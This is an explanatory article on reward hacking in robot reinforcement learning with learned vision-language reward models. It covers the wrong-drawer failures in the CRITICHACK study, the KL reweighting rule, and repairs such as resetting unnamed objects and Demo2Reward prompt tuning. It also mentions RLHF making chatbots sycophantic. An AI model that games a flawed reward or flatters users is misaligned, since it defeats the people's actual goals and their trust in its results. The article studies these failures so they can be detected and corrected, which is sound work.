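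The same goes for the meaning of "on" and for the coffee. RoboReward might give a 4 or a 5 to a mug that overlaps the edge of the coaster, depending on what the people and models behind its grades counted as a minor requirement. A reward model may well mark down a spill, since successful demonstrations seldom include one, but the lower score would still rest on a guess about what most speakers want.

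A goal image can supply some of the missing details, but Zhang and colleagues note that someone has to prepare it and that a different camera angle can disrupt the comparison. Liang, Lin and colleagues suggest giving the reward model a list of objects, constraints and their order, so it can check each one separately. For the mug, the list might include "the blue one", "fully inside the coaster" and "no liquid on the table". The speaker would still have to provide these items, or the robot would have to ask for them before training began.

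Adding detail to an instruction helps only if the reward model uses it. In the November tests, general models usually scored a half-finished job higher when the instruction asked for only the finished half, so the wording did affect their scores. But they had trouble with wrong destinations, which shows that the effect is unreliable even when the instruction specifies what to do rather than how to do it. The benchmark's labels mostly cover objects, destinations, order and results, so it barely tests whether adding "by the handle" would change a score.

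Rewording an instruction can also change the score, even when the meaning stays the same. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests reward models with paraphrased instructions on 2,390 recorded attempts, and reports contradictory scores for the same attempt. A robot trained with such a reward model could learn different behaviour from "put the mug on the coaster" than from "place the mug on the coaster", though both ask for the same thing.

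## What robots learn when trained on an imperfect reward model

A reward model can score recorded videos accurately and still teach a robot the wrong behaviour, because training changes how often each behaviour occurs. Suppose a robot is told to put a mug on a coaster, but in one of a hundred recorded attempts it puts the mug on a saucer and the reward model scores this as a success. The mistake lowers the model's accuracy by only one percentage point. But if the saucer is easier to reach, a policy trained on the score may end up using it nearly every time, and the model will then be wrong about nearly every attempt.

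This is reward hacking. The arm that flipped its brick and the policies that Schroeder and colleagues trained on GPT-5's scores did the same thing. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that hacking is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, but the proof doesn't show how much harm results. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that most documented cases have been benign and that designers could usually fix the objective. They argue that a fixed, faulty objective becomes more dangerous as the agent becomes more competent, because an incompetent agent can do little to exploit the fault.

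### Wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty rewards into three kinds, using the example of a city that wants short commutes and low emissions:

- **Wrong weights:** The proxy reward measures the right things but misjudges their importance. For example, it penalises hard acceleration, which causes emissions, too lightly.
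- **Wrong concept:** The proxy measures something that only seems equivalent to the goal, such as the average speed of cars instead of the time people spend commuting.
- **Wrong scope:** The proxy covers only part of the relevant area or time. If the city monitors speeds only on highways, congestion may move to local streets.

In the mug example, the tilt penalty may be too small, tilt may be a poor measure of whether coffee spills, or the camera may show the table but not the floor.

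Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards for simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and trained networks of different sizes on them. In five of the nine cases, the resulting policies had a low true reward. In four of those, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size.

One of the sudden drops happened where cars joined a highway from a ramp. The proxy was average speed, and the true reward depended on commuting time. Small networks let the car they controlled merge, which briefly slowed the traffic. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway kept their speed. This raised the average, but the people in the stopped car made no progress. The proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated here, but hacking also occurred where the correlation was clearly positive.

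### The middle drawer

Anyone who measured commuting times would have noticed the stopped car. In October 2026, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, described a kind of hacking that can go unnoticed even when someone measures true success. (They are not the Luo and colleagues who trained robots to insert memory cards.)

A simulated arm stands in front of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. The instruction is "open the middle drawer", and each attempt has one of three outcomes:

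- **Success:** The middle drawer ends up at least 54 millimetres open.
- **Wrong-drawer failure:** The task fails, and the arm opens the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further.
- **Other failure:** The task fails in any other way.

The simulator determines the outcome from the exact drawer positions, which the reward model never receives. Robometer, the reward model that learned from comparing attempts, gets the instruction and eight images. The reward is its estimate of the probability of success.

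After learning from demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning for 5,040 attempts per run. For comparison, they trained the same policy in the same way on true completion, which is how far the middle drawer was open. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
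|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its developers' training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five runs trained on Robometer's scores increased both successes and wrong-drawer failures. The runs rewarded for true completion differed only in the reward, so Robometer's scores must have caused the extra wrong-drawer failures. Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result.

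The recipe in the third row rewards progress and counts an attempt as finished once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of attempts, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

Luo and colleagues also ran the trained policies on a real arm and cabinet without further training, with 120 trials for each kind of policy. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained on Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained on true completion in 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion. The policies trained on Robometer clearly opened the wrong drawer more often than those trained on true completion, but the size of the 14.2-point gap is uncertain (95% interval of about 4 to 25 points).

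### Why the usual checks passed

Developers usually check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that the robot succeeds more often after training on it. *Large Reward Models* (2026), for example, reports higher success rates in simulation and on four real tasks. Robometer passed both checks on the drawer task.

The usual measure for the first check is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures, it was 0.539. The overall figure is a weighted average,

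A = λ · A_wrong + (1 − λ) · A_other

where λ is the share of failures that opened the wrong drawer. There were 72 of these among 424 failures, so λ is 0.17, and Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was 0.914:

0.17 · 0.539 + 0.83 · 0.914 = 0.850

In most of the failures, the robot had achieved so little that the failure was easy to recognise. These easy cases hid the fact that Robometer could barely distinguish one drawer from another.

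The success rate rose because training mainly converted those easy failures. Luo and colleagues showed this with a second initial policy, which had already had some training on learned rewards. They compared its attempts with those of five Robometer-trained versions from the same starting positions. The trained versions were better at opening drawers, including the wrong one. Of the attempts that had failed without opening the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes.

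### The reweighting rule

A simple model of this kind of training explains the pattern. The policy maximises

J(π) = E[r(τ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(τ) is the reward for rollout τ, and π and π₀ are the probabilities of rollouts under the new and the initial policy. KL is the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the new policy's rollouts, which measures how far it has moved from the initial one. The number β sets how much reward is needed to justify a move. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the second term, the best policy for a language model would produce only the highest-scoring text, over and over.

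With the second term, the best policy is

π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives for whole rollouts, is short. Solving this equation for the reward gives

r(τ) = β log(π\*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β log Z

Putting this into J makes π₀ cancel out:

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* maximizes J.

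After training, the frequency of a behaviour is therefore proportional to its old frequency times exp(reward/β). Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the initial policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Take the drawer policy's initial frequencies and suppose that successes and wrong-drawer failures both score 0.8, other failures score 0.3 and β is 0.5 (the scores and β are invented). The multipliers are exp(1.6) = 4.95 and exp(0.6) = 1.82, which gives:

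- success: 0.172 · 4.95 = 0.852
- wrong drawer: 0.141 · 4.95 = 0.698
- other failure: 0.687 · 1.82 = 1.252

Dividing each by their sum, 2.80, gives new frequencies of about 30%, 25% and 45%. The next table also gives results for other wrong-drawer scores and for a smaller β, which means stronger optimisation.

| Score for wrong drawer | β | Success (%) | Wrong drawer (%) | Other failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
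| Before training | – | 17 | 14 | 69 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 29 | 29 | 42 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 14 | 86 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 37 | 9 | 54 |

In the second row, wrong-drawer failures become more common although they score no higher than successes. When optimisation is weak, a behaviour becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts, which is 0.46 here. Robometer's actual averages for the initial policy were 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 overall, so both outcomes were bound to become more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the same condition for chatbots in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training makes a chatbot agree with users' false beliefs more often if its reward model scores agreement above correction on average.

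In the fourth row, the wrong drawer scores slightly higher than success, and strong optimisation makes it the dominant outcome. Luo and colleagues observed this in an experiment where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of starting noise. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 and successes fell from 12 to 4. The success rate reveals the problem only at this stage. Stopping earlier doesn't prevent it, because in the main experiments wrong-drawer failures had already begun to rise at the first checkpoint.

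The rule predicts directions better than amounts. For Robometer, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2, and the measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. For a success classifier trained on the simulator's labels, it predicted a 33-point gain in success, about twice the actual gain. The rule only changes how often the initial policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas real training also produces new ones.

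### A prediction made before training

The rule needs only the initial policy's attempts and their scores, so Luo and colleagues could test it in advance. In their second task, a robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The decoy was either blue or almost the same red as the target.

The initial policy tended to choose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the target. The decoy's scores therefore had to be compared with the target's, not with the average across all attempts. With the near-red decoy, Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second of the two positions, whether it was the target or the decoy.

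Luo and colleagues predicted that training on Robometer would make wrong stacks more common if the near-red decoy was in the second position, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. They predicted no increase for the reverse arrangement, and the rate fell from 18% to zero. Wrong stacks also fell to zero, as predicted, when the target was in the first position and the robot trained with both decoys.

Before training, developers can label the initial policy's attempts, score them with the reward model, and see whether wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace. This check requires between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, and on a real robot a person can label the videos by hand. Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies, in seven of them before training, and it was correct in all nine.

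But someone has to work out which behaviours compete. In the reverse arrangement, stacks of the decoy averaged 0.52, compared with 0.34 for all attempts, so the comparison that worked for drawers would have wrongly predicted an increase.

### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues corrected the reward without retraining Robometer. After each attempt, their software takes the simulator's record of the eight moments that Robometer would be shown, puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and re-renders the images. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, and the instruction didn't name that drawer, the new images show it in its original position, so there is no progress for Robometer to reward.

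This lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. When policies were trained on the new scores, their success rate rose by 14.1 points and their rate of wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as when they were trained on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

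Redrawing the images without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset. Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any object the instruction didn't name had moved more than a millimetre, lowered the number of successes to 25. The initial policy had succeeded 88 times, but it had also nudged another drawer in 85 of those attempts.

The repair needs no outcome labels, but it does need the position of every object at each of the eight moments, which objects the instruction names, and how the scene would look if the other objects had not moved. It therefore depends on the state variables that reward models were supposed to make unnecessary, and a robot that trains in a kitchen can't use it. The trials on the real arm show that the finished policy doesn't need these variables.

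The reset can also hide damage. If the instruction is "put the mug on the coaster" and the robot pushes a laptop off the table, the new images will show the laptop back in its place. Along with the reward for moving the wrong object, the method removes any penalty the reward model might have given for disturbing the laptop.

### Tuning the prompt from demonstrations

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., June 2026) describes a method that changes the reward model's prompt instead of its images. The reward model, Qwen3-VL 8B, receives images of an attempt and outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure. With an ordinary task description, it often output 1 before the task was complete. In one simulated task, which required putting a nut on a peg, a policy trained on these outputs received more and more reward without ever doing so.

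The method, Demo2Reward, starts with three to ten successful demonstrations, in which a person has marked when the task is complete. The software cuts each one off at every possible point, which produces many examples of unfinished work and some of finished work. A second vision-language model then sees examples that the reward model misjudged and rewrites the prompt. The software keeps the new version if it raises

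(share of failures recognised) + 0.01 · (share of successes recognised)

and repeats this 100 times. The small weight on successes reflects how much more damage false rewards do than missed ones. To avoid ending up with a prompt that always leads to 0, Gumbsch and colleagues run the search ten times and keep the best result.

On a task of picking up and placing a can, the new prompt reduced false rewards from 26.1% of the unfinished examples to none, but the reward model also began to miss 31.2% of the successes. This can be a good trade under the reweighting rule. If the same rates held for a policy's own attempts and β were 0.5, reweighting would multiply the ratio of successes to failures by 2.8 with the old prompt and by 5.4 with the new one.

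Policies trained with the tuned prompts did better in simulation and on a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, the arm's success rate was 20 points higher than with the untuned prompt and about the same as when it was trained with a hand-defined measure of success.

The new prompts specify some details that the original instruction left out. For instance, "place it onto a peg" became a requirement that the nut be fully seated with no visible gap. But some of the additions come from incidental features of the demonstrations or from the model's misperceptions. One prompt calls a blue stick red, and another requires a small green dot to be visible near the coffee machine. Such details could mislead the reward model if the lighting or the camera changed, and Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts may overfit.

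The method would probably not have prevented the wrong-drawer failures. All its failure examples are unfinished parts of good demonstrations, so none shows a robot completing the same action on a different object. A developer could add such examples, but a better prompt helps only if the reward model can connect the prompt's words with the right drawer.

### The word "middle"

To test whether Robometer could make this connection, Luo and colleagues changed the instruction but kept the videos the same. The table gives Robometer's average scores.

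| Instruction | Middle drawer opened | Only upper drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "pick up the cup" | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer's scores depended on the part of the instruction about opening a drawer, since they fell sharply when the instruction was about a cup. But asking for the top drawer raised the score for opening the middle one. RoboReward also scored opening the middle drawer higher than opening the top one when the instruction named the top one.

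The instruction therefore contained the necessary information, but the reward model failed to use it. A clarifying question can help when an instruction is ambiguous, such as when it mentions a mug and there are two on the table, but here the speaker would only repeat the word "middle". The policy was built for this one task and acted on its observations, so during reinforcement learning the word could influence it only through the reward model's score.

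Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on videos of the instructed action performed on a different object in the scene. Robometer and RoboReward had already been trained on videos paired with the wrong instructions, but evidently too few of those mismatches were as slight as a video of the upper drawer opening paired with the instruction "open the middle drawer".
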